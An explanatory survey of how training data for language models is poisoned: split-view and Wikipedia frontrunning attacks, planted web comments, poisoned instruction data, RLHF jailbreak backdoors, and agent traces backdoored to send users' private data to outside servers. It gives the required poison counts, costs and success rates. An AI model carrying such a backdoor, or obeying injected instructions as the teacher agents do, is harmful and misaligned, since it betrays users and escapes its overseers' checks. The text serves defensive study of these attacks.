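# Poisoning the training data of language models: how hidden backdoors get in, what they do and how they are found

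## The training pipeline and what it means to poison it

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next, and a chatbot or coding agent repeats that step thousands of times. The rules for these predictions are implicit in the model's weights, billions of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Whoever supplies that text therefore has some influence over what the model will do. In data poisoning, an attacker abuses that influence by placing content in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. The result may be a general loss of quality, or a hidden rule that has no effect until a particular word or phrase appears.

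### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, divides AI development into stages that run from collecting data, through two rounds of training, to deployment and later updates. Companies seldom publish the details. Olmo 3, a project from the Allen Institute for AI, and K2-Horizon, from a university in Abu Dhabi, release nearly everything, so they give the clearest view of who supplies the data and who looks at it.

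The training data comes mostly from the public web, so anyone who can put a page online is a potential supplier. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, which copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Automatic rules removed blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page by its resemblance to a set of reference texts, and the team used the scores to decide what to keep and in what proportion. Web pages made up 76 per cent of the resulting mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, and academic papers and code made up most of the rest.

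None of these filters tests whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it, and people can read only a tiny sample of the pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes grading 7.75 billion web documents by machine. It lists inspecting random documents among the project's most valuable practices, because doing so exposed many faults in the pipeline.

Other models now also write a good part of the training text. Of the 22 trillion tokens in the main K2-Horizon corpus, about 10 trillion are synthetic. The developers left most of these unverified, without comparing mathematical solutions with reference answers or running the generated programs. They argue that a model learns from each token, so a solution with a wrong final answer still provides thousands of tokens of valid steps, and the few bad ones amount to ordinary noise. That seems right for accidental mistakes, which push the model in many different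 directions, but an attacker can plant errors that all push it the same way.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run this text through the model and adjust the weights so that each actual next token becomes a little more probable. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. That time included midtraining, a shorter stretch on selected material, in which more than half of the text was synthetic. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but continues text and does not reliably answer requests.

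Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent, usually in several steps:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues training on examples of good responses. People write some of these and other models write many. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather such data from outside contractors. The sets are smaller than a web crawl, though not always small enough to read: SFT for the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens.
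- **Preference training** uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model earns a reward for answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward. Paid annotators, users or other models supply the judgements. Annotation projects have written instructions and procedures for settling disagreements, but there is often no correct answer to check against, because the judgement is itself the data.
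- **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** has the model attempt a problem while a program, the verifier, scores the outcome, for instance by testing the code that the model wrote. Developers supply the tasks and the verifier, and the model generates its own attempts. The check is strict, but it covers only what the verifier measures.

Operators continue to collect training data after they deploy a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how operators record requests, answers and user ratings and use them in later fine-tuning, which makes users a source of training data too.

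Outsiders can rarely tell how carefully a given developer did any of this. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) compared the documentation of 41 models or groups of models with 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. Entries met an average of 8.9 criteria. Among the 27 entries whose developers released weights but little else, 23 gave the size of the training data, five adequately explained how the developers had obtained it, and none broke it down by subject to the required standard. A developer that discloses little may still have checked its data well, but a buyer has to take that on trust.

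### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is a training text that an attacker wrote or altered. Some poisoning causes a model to make more mistakes for every user, and ordinary quality tests have a fair chance of detecting the damage. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden rule the model learns that makes it misbehave only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates the rule, and the payload is the behaviour the attacker wants the rule to produce. For example, a model with a backdoor might summarise contracts accurately but leave out the unfavourable clauses (the payload) whenever a certain company's name (the trigger) appears.

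Data poisoning is older than language models; early work on attacking machine learning dealt with spam filters. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) degraded a classifier of handwritten digits. In the runs they show, adding one crafted example to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, though their attacker knew the training data. Backdoors in neural networks followed in *BadNets*, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector that mistook more than 90 per cent of stop signs for speed limits when they bore a small sticker. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three points of normal. Their attacker ran the whole training process, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this much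 control was unnecessary. An attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the data could add about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 and give a face recognition system a backdoor that worked over 90 per cent of the time. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built backdoors into pretrained language models that survived fine-tuning on clean data. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used 50 poisoned examples to make a classifier of film reviews rate negative sentences as positive whenever they contained a chosen phrase. The attack always worked when the poisoned examples contained the phrase, and for one film title it worked 49 per cent of the time even when none of them did. These were among the first attacks on text but not the very first, since the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures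 on Deep Learning* (2020) already lists a backdoor in a text classifier.

Gu and colleagues also put the attacker's aim in a form that carries over to language models. Let P(x) = 1 if an input x contains the trigger, and P(x) = 0 if it does not. A backdoored model has to meet two conditions:

1. On the user's own test data, its accuracy is at least a*, the level at which the user accepts the model.
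2. Whenever P(x) = 1, it gives the output that the attacker chose for x, which differs from the output of an honestly trained model.

Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Ordinary test data rarely contains the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass every test a careful user thinks to run.

A trigger need not be secret. If it is an odd string of characters, probably only the attacker will ever type it. Wallace and colleagues instead used names and everyday phrases as triggers. Ordinary users type these all the time, so they set off the payload without knowing it.

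### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tests with the trigger in which the model produces the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which it behaves normally. Souly and colleagues also measure how precise the backdoor is, using near-trigger accuracy, the share of tests with a similar but wrong trigger in which the model behaves normally.

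Suppose a researcher tests four models with 200 prompts of each kind and counts all abnormal behavior as the payload. The figures are invented.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no poison | 4/200 = 2% | 196/200 = 98% | 196/200 = 98% |
| B | 180/200 = 90% | 195/200 = 97.5% | 192/200 = 96% |
| C | 184/200 = 92% | 194/200 = 97% | 70/200 = 35% |
| D | 120/200 = 60% | 82/200 = 41% | 80/200 = 40% |

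Model B has a precise backdoor. Model C has a slightly higher ASR, but its backdoor also fires on 65 per cent of the near misses, so users are more likely to set it off by accident. Model D is broken rather than partly backdoored. Its ASR is 60 per cent, but it also misbehaves on 59 per cent of prompts without the trigger, so the trigger adds only one percentage point.

The table includes model A because an ASR means little without a clean model's rate to compare it with. Even a clean model sometimes produces the payload by accident. In one experiment by Kurita and colleagues, adding the trigger words to negative reviews made an unpoisoned model classify 4.2 per cent of them as positive.

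The remaining measure is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, usually counted in tokens. Suppose Model B's training data held 10 billion tokens in 20 million documents, and 500 of those documents, each 1,000 tokens long, were poisoned. The rate is 500,000 / 10,000,000,000, or 0.005 per cent. Counted in documents, the rate for the same attack is 500 / 20,000,000, or 0.0025 per cent. The rate also falls whenever the developer adds clean text, even though the attack hasn't changed. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for their largest.

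### Where the attacker stands

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish text. This person cannot see the developer's filters and does not know whether a crawler will collect the page or whether it will pass screening. Wallace and colleagues already considered this attacker in 2020, noting that developers scrape untrusted documents from the web and often never inspect them.

Data contributors have more direct access to training than people who can only publish text on the web. They include contractors who write demonstrations, annotators who rank answers and users whose ratings are used in training. They contribute to a stage that uses less data, where each item is meant to teach a specific behaviour. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this route less well than that of poisoning web text.

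An attacker may also release datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights that others can download and build on). Kurita and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a copy of a well-known model, or a version supposedly specialised in some field. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a malicious trainer can, besides adding data, change the training settings or even set weights by hand. Results from that scenario are therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve with a web page. The publisher's disadvantage is that the victim usually trains the model further on data the publisher does not control.

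The last kind of attacker is an insider. Chen and colleagues argue that one compromised member of a data-collection team could slip in a few dozen poisoned samples. An insider may also know how the screening works, or run it.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks look like poisoning from the outside but need different remedies. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that a finished model processes, such as an email or a web page. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a new session without that text is unaffected, whereas a poisoned model has the fault in every session.

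Tampering with documents fetched at answer time is similar to poisoning training data. Many systems look up passages in a separate collection and give them to the model along with the question. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that operators can update this collection independently of the model, so deleting a bad document stops the model from drawing on it. Removing a document from the training data after training doesn't change the model's weights. However, a web page that misleads a search-equipped chatbot today may be in somebody's pretraining data next year, and logged conversations may be used for fine-tuning.

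Malware in model files is a separate problem from poisoning. A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft noted in a February 2026 blog post. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads the file. In February 2024, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Conventional security tools are the first defence because they can scan for malicious code. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern spread across numbers that look like any others, with no malicious code to find, so a file that passes every malware check may still contain one. Microsoft therefore built a separate scanner for these backdoors.

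## How poisoned content gets into pretraining data

Most research on poisoning starts with the poison already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker could get it there in the first place. An outsider who publishes a web page cannot be sure that it will end up in a dataset, but they found two ways to remove much of that uncertainty. Both exploit the gap between when someone checks a web page and when someone copies it.

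*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, but pretraining sets are too large to verify fully. That makes pretraining data the natural target for an outsider.

### Split-view poisoning

A dataset of captioned images may be just a list of billions of web addresses with captions, because storing the images themselves would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the images downloads them from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them controls what the old addresses return. In split-view poisoning, later users receive an image the attacker chose instead of the one the dataset's maintainer saw. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are part of the list.

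Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. For 1,000 dollars, the share ranged from at least 0.02 per cent to 0.79 per cent across the ten datasets. A table of 2023 figures in the paper's later version gives a range of about 0.01 to 0.61 per cent. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have controlled 0.1 per cent of it for 1,000 dollars, because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses and some of the earliest domains had expired before they finished.

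To test the effect of such a small share, the team simulated an attack on its own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, it replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model gave the intended wrong label to 60 per cent of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter built on the same model classified about 90 per cent of the targeted harmless pictures as unsafe.

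The attack also depends on people still downloading images from the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, answered every request with "not found" and logged who sent it. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack, and found none.

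All the split-view tests used image datasets, mostly of captioned pictures and in three cases of faces, so their results have limited relevance to language models, which learn mainly from text. Common Crawl stores each page as its crawler received it, so a later change of owner doesn't affect developers who use the stored copies. The danger is greater for models that also learn from pictures, because developers still download the pictures from lists of web addresses.

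The remedy is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash beside each image's address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The user's download program discards any image whose hash does not match the published one. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, they added these checks to six of the ten datasets.

Hashes protect only the people who check them, and checking means discarding data. Two of the older datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the programs written to download them ignored the hashes. A hash also can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change, such as a website resizing its pictures. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a careful user would have had to discard more than 60 per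 cent of what remained. A more tolerant comparison would keep many of these images, but Carlini and colleagues rejected it because an attacker could get round it. They report that the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of their paper, all without hashes.

### Frontrunning poisoning

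In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article shortly before Wikipedia copies it into a snapshot that developers use as training data. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopaedia twice a month. Almost anyone can edit an article, but volunteers reverse most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would usually be gone before the next snapshot. Each snapshot keeps whatever the article contained at the moment of copying. Later edits don't change it, whether they come from an attacker or from a volunteer who corrects the live article a minute later.

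To get a malicious edit into a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker has to know roughly when the article will be copied. When Carlini and colleagues examined the English snapshots in 2022, the process took nearly a day and went through the articles in a regular order, so the copying time for most articles could be predicted to within about half an hour. When volunteers reversed an edit, they took more than an hour to do so in about 32 per cent of cases.

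A malicious edit enters the snapshot only if it comes before the copying and nobody reverses it in between. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated, for each article,

chance of inclusion = (1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance of reversal before copying),

and took the average over all articles. They made no edits themselves and worked from an 18-month record of other people's. The average was 6.5 per cent.

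The 6.5 per cent figure means that a well-timed edit would have had roughly a one in fifteen chance of ending up in the snapshot. An attacker could not in practice have poisoned 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, because the site limits the rate of editing and bans abusers, and Carlini and colleagues think poisoning on that scale is unlikely. Their estimate is cautious in other respects. Where the time of copying was uncertain, they assumed whatever was worse for the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article. Since known attacks need far less than 6.5 per cent of a dataset, the weakness would be serious even if the true figure were much lower.

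Of 35 other languages, 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates for all 35 ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the timing is more regular. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a successful edit has more effect.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies that lengthen the time a bad edit must survive. One is to copy the articles in random order. Reviewers needed 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so if the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be protected from a random malicious edit. This assumes that the attacker does not repeat the edit from new accounts. The other remedy is to hold back the finished snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the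 meantime. Moderators would reverse 90 per cent of the bad edits with a wait of one day, compared with 50 per cent with a wait of five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended hashes and randomised or delayed snapshots in *AI Data Security* (2025). They also repeated Carlini and colleagues' caveat that a delay helps only if moderators can tell that an edit is bad. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) traced the influence of 125 Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates on small language models. The edits were factual, sourced and within the site's rules, so moderators had no reason to act. This was advocacy rather than poisoning, but it shows that a change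 can pass review honestly and still affect what a model learns.

Neither remedy works for the web at large. The NSA and its partners note that a general crawl has no trusted curator to notice a malicious edit and no original version from which to calculate a hash. They suggest trusting only material that appears on many separate sites, so that an attacker would have to poison a large number of them. They advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. Developers of general-purpose language models could hardly follow that advice, because their models learn mostly from the web.

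### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the corpus behind Olmo 3, so an attack that relies on it leaves nearly all of the training data untouched. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack that could reach the rest. The attacker, who owns no website and does not know which pages a developer will collect, uses automated accounts to spread comments across other people's pages, as a propagandist does on social media. Most of the comments will never reach a training set, and the study aimed to estimate how many would.

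Graf and colleagues express the chance that a planted comment ends up in the final data as a product of three factors:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is injectable if the attacker can put a comment on it. The comment is captured if the crawler stores it and it remains after a program extracts the page's plain text, removing menus and other clutter. The comment is not filtered if the page then passes the developer's quality tests. Each factor applies only to pages that passed the previous step, so the factors can be multiplied.

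For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then took stored copies of such pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 38 words, and ran the extraction program. The planted text survived in 71.9 per cent of cases. Finally they applied the open filters behind Olmo 3, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed. The estimate is therefore

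0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

Applied to an imaginary crawl of 100,000 pages, the rates for the separate steps give these numbers:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| All crawled pages | | 100,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
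| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters removed most of the pages, but rarely because of the poison. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5 per cent passed, compared with 7.2 per cent when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, a difference they do not regard as significant. The filters score a whole page at a time, and a few dozen words in the comments seldom change the result, so whether a comment gets through depends mainly on the rest of the page. In another experiment, a language model revised the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly.

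Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. This comparison overstates the attacker's reach, partly because it assumes an attempt on every page that Common Crawl collects. It also counts documents, and a poisoned page may contain a long article and only one planted comment, so the share of tokens would be much smaller. A more useful calculation starts from the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get the 250 that were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, and they consider this feasible with automated posting.

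The estimate has weaknesses, most of which may make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4 per cent figure covers every page with comments, including pages that accept comments only from registered users. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23 per cent, had a form open to people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the later steps at the same rate as the others, the result would drop from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. Websites may also block automated posts in ways that a stored copy of the page does not show. Graf and colleagues did not test this on live sites because that could have harmed the sites and their users, but they confirmed on private test sites that a posted comment appears in the text a crawler would store.

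The estimate could also be too low. Common Crawl stands in for the crawlers of the large AI companies, and the filtering rate comes from one open pipeline, so a company with looser filters might admit many more comments. For an attack to work, the comments must also affect the finished model. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted comments, the effect was clear after pretraining but largely gone from the bigger of these models after fine-tuning.

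### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements did not work as a route for poisoned text, although they seem more promising than comments because an advertiser can pay to place text on thousands of pages without asking their owners. Advertising networks usually choose an advertisement when a visitor opens the page, and a script in the visitor's browser then loads it. Common Crawl stores the page without running its scripts, so it usually misses the advertisement. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

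Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the team reopened 10,000 pages with a program that behaves like a full browser. Most of the slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Text appeared directly in the page in 5.6 per cent of slots. It consisted of suggested links from the advertising network and stray fragments of code, and none came from an advertiser. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner approves, which would be hard for an attacker to place in large numbers.

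Poisoning through advertisements failed because browsers isolate advertisements from the rest of the page. They do this for other reasons, and the protection for training data is a side effect. An estimate based only on how many pages carry advertisements would have made this look like the most promising route, so the intermediate steps need to be measured too.

### What quality filters remove

The filtering rate reported by Graf and colleagues comes from a single pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares pipelines using material from outside the laboratory. Some opponents of AI training have set up websites that feed generated text to crawlers, and one service generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses. Three annotators read a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 68 per cent,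 such as an invented fact, faulty logic or a misused software function.

The team ran the text through three open pipelines, which let through 0.1 per cent, 13.0 per cent and 50.8 per cent of it. If the share of planted comments that survives varies anything like as much between pipelines, the 5.5 per cent in Graf and colleagues' calculation applies to one developer and should not be used for the whole industry.

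Even the strict pipelines did not reject the text for its mistakes. Much of it resembled technical documentation, and the two strictest also rejected more than 99 per cent of a sample of genuine documentation. The strictest pipeline's quality classifier was no better at spotting the errors. Used alone, it passed 42.6 per cent of the service's text but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl.

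Code gives the clearest comparison because the poisoned and ordinary files were similar in form. In an open pipeline for code, 93.6 per cent of the service's files passed, against 95.0 per cent of ordinary files from public repositories. Annotators had found defects in 66.5 per cent of the sampled code, and filtering reduced this only to 65.2 per cent. The pipeline checks only the form of the code, so valid code that contains errors can pass. These figures assume that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, where a developer might collect it.

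Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this service's output, so it may not be effective poison. They therefore repeated the test with material from three published attacks that do work on models, and compared each poisoned document with its clean original. Across all the filters and pipelines, the survival rates of the two versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version survived more often. Ordinary quality filters therefore reduce the amount of poison mainly because they discard text of all kinds.

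Zhang and colleagues also followed generated pages through a real crawl. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that feed such text to crawlers. Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training set, so the team also searched FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text for training models. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from one of the sites in two 2025 crawls, and the team found one of them in the parts of FineWeb made from those crawls. That rate, 2.8 per cent, is close to the 3.0 per cent of stored pages from the site that passed the team's own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. One page is thin evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering, on which Graf and colleagues also rely, can give realistic rates. The page was harmless nonsense from a program that strings words together, with no trigger or payload.

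### What rewriting removes

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose to make them better training text. Rewriting can also remove poison. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They inserted each kind into at least 250 pages that had passed the filters, then had a model paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

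| Planted text | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the question | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A false claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

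Paraphrasing keeps a passage's meaning but changes its wording, so it nearly always removed gibberish, which has no meaning, and meaningless triggers, which look like typing errors. About two thirds of the false claims remained, and paraphrasing improved their English. The content of the harmful answers usually survived without the trigger, so such a page could still teach a model something undesirable, but no longer a backdoor.

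These results come from one rewriting model with one instruction, and another model might keep more or less of the poisoned content. Developers also rewrite only part of their data. In that part, rewriting should protect fairly well against backdoors that depend on odd strings of characters, but only weakly against plain falsehoods.

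## How poisoned content gets into fine-tuning data, human feedback and shared models

Post-training data is harder for an outsider to reach than the public web, but each example in it has more influence on the model. Publishing a trained checkpoint gives an attacker the most control.

### Instruction data

Developers rarely write all of their instruction data, the requests and good responses used for SFT. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) noted that one popular collection combines many public datasets, and that OpenAI had used examples submitted by its users. The attacker they consider can add examples to such a collection but cannot control how the developer trains the model.

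"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" describes an attack on open models that learn to carry out many different tasks from written instructions. Each poisoned training example contained a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name. After training on about 100 of these examples, the model tended to classify texts that mentioned the phrase as negative. In another version of the attack, the model produced useless output whenever the phrase appeared. Both effects carried over to tasks that were not in the training data, so an attacker does not need to poison the particular task that a victim will later use.

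In one variant, the poisoned examples all had correct answers, so a reviewer checking the answers would have found no mistakes. Filtering out suspicious examples gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate.

The experiment began with poisoned examples already in the collection, so it doesn't show how often a dataset's maintainers would accept them. The models were also simpler than a current assistant, which goes through preference training afterwards. Other attacks on instruction data have succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with very little added text, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

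### Human feedback

In RLHF, people's ratings affect the assistant only indirectly. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer first uses their choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

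*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines a malicious rater who can write requests as well as judge the answers. The poison reaches the assistant in four steps:

1. The rater writes a request for something harmful, adds the trigger, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one.
2. From many such ratings, the reward model learns to score harmful answers higher when the trigger is present.
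3. During reinforcement learning, the assistant earns a higher score for complying with a triggered request than for refusing it.
4. The assistant learns to comply whenever it sees the trigger, and still refuses harmful requests without it.

The finished backdoor turns off the assistant's refusals for any request, whatever the subject.

When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy at picking out the less harmful answer to a triggered request fell from 75 to 44 per cent. Getting the backdoor into the assistant was much harder, and took a poisoning rate of around 5 per cent for models with up to 13 billion weights.

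They attribute the difference to the two phases of training and to the attacker's inability to write the assistant's answers. An attacker who poisons instruction data supplies the exact text that the model learns to imitate, but a malicious rater influences only the scores, so the assistant has to produce harmful answers itself before training can reward them. A reward model with an accuracy of 44 per cent also prefers the harmful answer only slightly more than half the time, which makes the training signal weak and inconsistent. The payload is also broad, since it has to override refusals on every subject, whereas Wan and colleagues only had to attach a bias to one phrase.

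How hard it is to poison 5 per cent of the comparisons depends on how the developer organises the rating. In a set of 100,000, an attacker would need to poison 5,000. One rater in a team of twenty could do that if everyone rated an equal share and nobody checked the work, but in a team of a thousand it would take fifty raters acting together. The result applies only to RLHF with a separate reward model, since DPO lacks the intermediate stage that weakened this attack. Safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, can also be poisoned if developers retrain them on examples that users supply.

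### Records of what agents do

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by browsing websites or looking up a customer's order. Developers train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Paying people to produce traces is expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the resulting traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to poison this process. In each case, the backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's private information, or a description of the user's task, to an outside server.

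They used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, an agent deals with simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena-Lite it completes 165 tasks on websites.

| Who the attacker is | What the attacker alters | ASR in customer service | ASR on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier of training data | Some of the traces | 97.1% (100 poisoned traces added to about 4,000) | 99.1% (454 poisoned steps added to about 45,000) |
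| Someone who controls a web page or tool | What the teacher sees while it collects traces | 100% (200 poisoned traces in about 4,000) | 91.7% (1,242 poisoned steps in about 54,000) |
| A publisher of models | The weights from which the developer starts | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1 per cent and 100 gave 97 per cent. On the web, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned examples to work. Boisvert and colleagues compare this with the findings of Souly and colleagues, who also poisoned fine-tuning data and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But the ASR jumped from 1 to 97 per cent over just twenty examples, so the exact threshold probably depends on details of the model and the training run. With 200 poisoned traces, the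 ASR was 47 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights and about 99.7 per cent for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The attack's success also depended on the kind of trigger. When poisoned examples made up 5 per cent of the web data, the attack success rate was 98.2 per cent with a trigger in ordinary language, but only 8.4 per cent with a random-looking string of the same length. Raising the poisoning rate to 25 per cent increased the random string's success rate to 59 per cent, but the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell from 21.6 to 11.4 per cent, a drop that a developer would have a fair chance of noticing.

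**Poisoned environments.** An attacker without access to the training data can hide instructions in a web page or a tool's output. If the teacher model encounters these instructions while collecting traces and obeys them, the pipeline stores the malicious action as a demonstration, and the student model learns from it. A prompt injection against one model can therefore alter the weights of another. For the web traces, the pipeline also used other models to describe each trace and judge its quality, and kept only high-scoring traces. Enough malicious traces passed both checks for the attack to succeed.

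The trigger in these tests was the injected text itself, and the student was already partly vulnerable to it. Before fine-tuning, the text made the student misbehave in 17 per cent of the customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of the web tasks. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 100 and 91.7 per cent. Some of the increase may not be due to the poisoning, because the comparison is with the untrained student and not with one trained on clean traces. The untrained student completed only 0.6 per cent of the web tasks, and training that makes an agent better at using tools may also make it better at carrying out an injected instruction.

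The researchers also controlled how often the teacher came across the planted text. An attacker on the open web would have to get a developer's teacher to visit the page containing that text, and the researchers did not estimate how likely that is. The attack is more plausible where a developer's agents regularly use an outside company's tool, because whoever controls the tool controls what it returns.

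A developer whose own data is clean can still start from a model that already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with starting models poisoned at rates of 50 per cent for customer service and 25 per cent for the web. A data supplier could not realistically reach these rates, but a model's publisher easily could, because it controls the entire dataset. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean examples, using up to about 5,000 in the customer-service test. The customer-service model had learned its backdoor from retail tasks and still responded to the trigger in airline tasks. The web model was fine-tuned on a clean version of the data that had been used to poison it, and its attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent.

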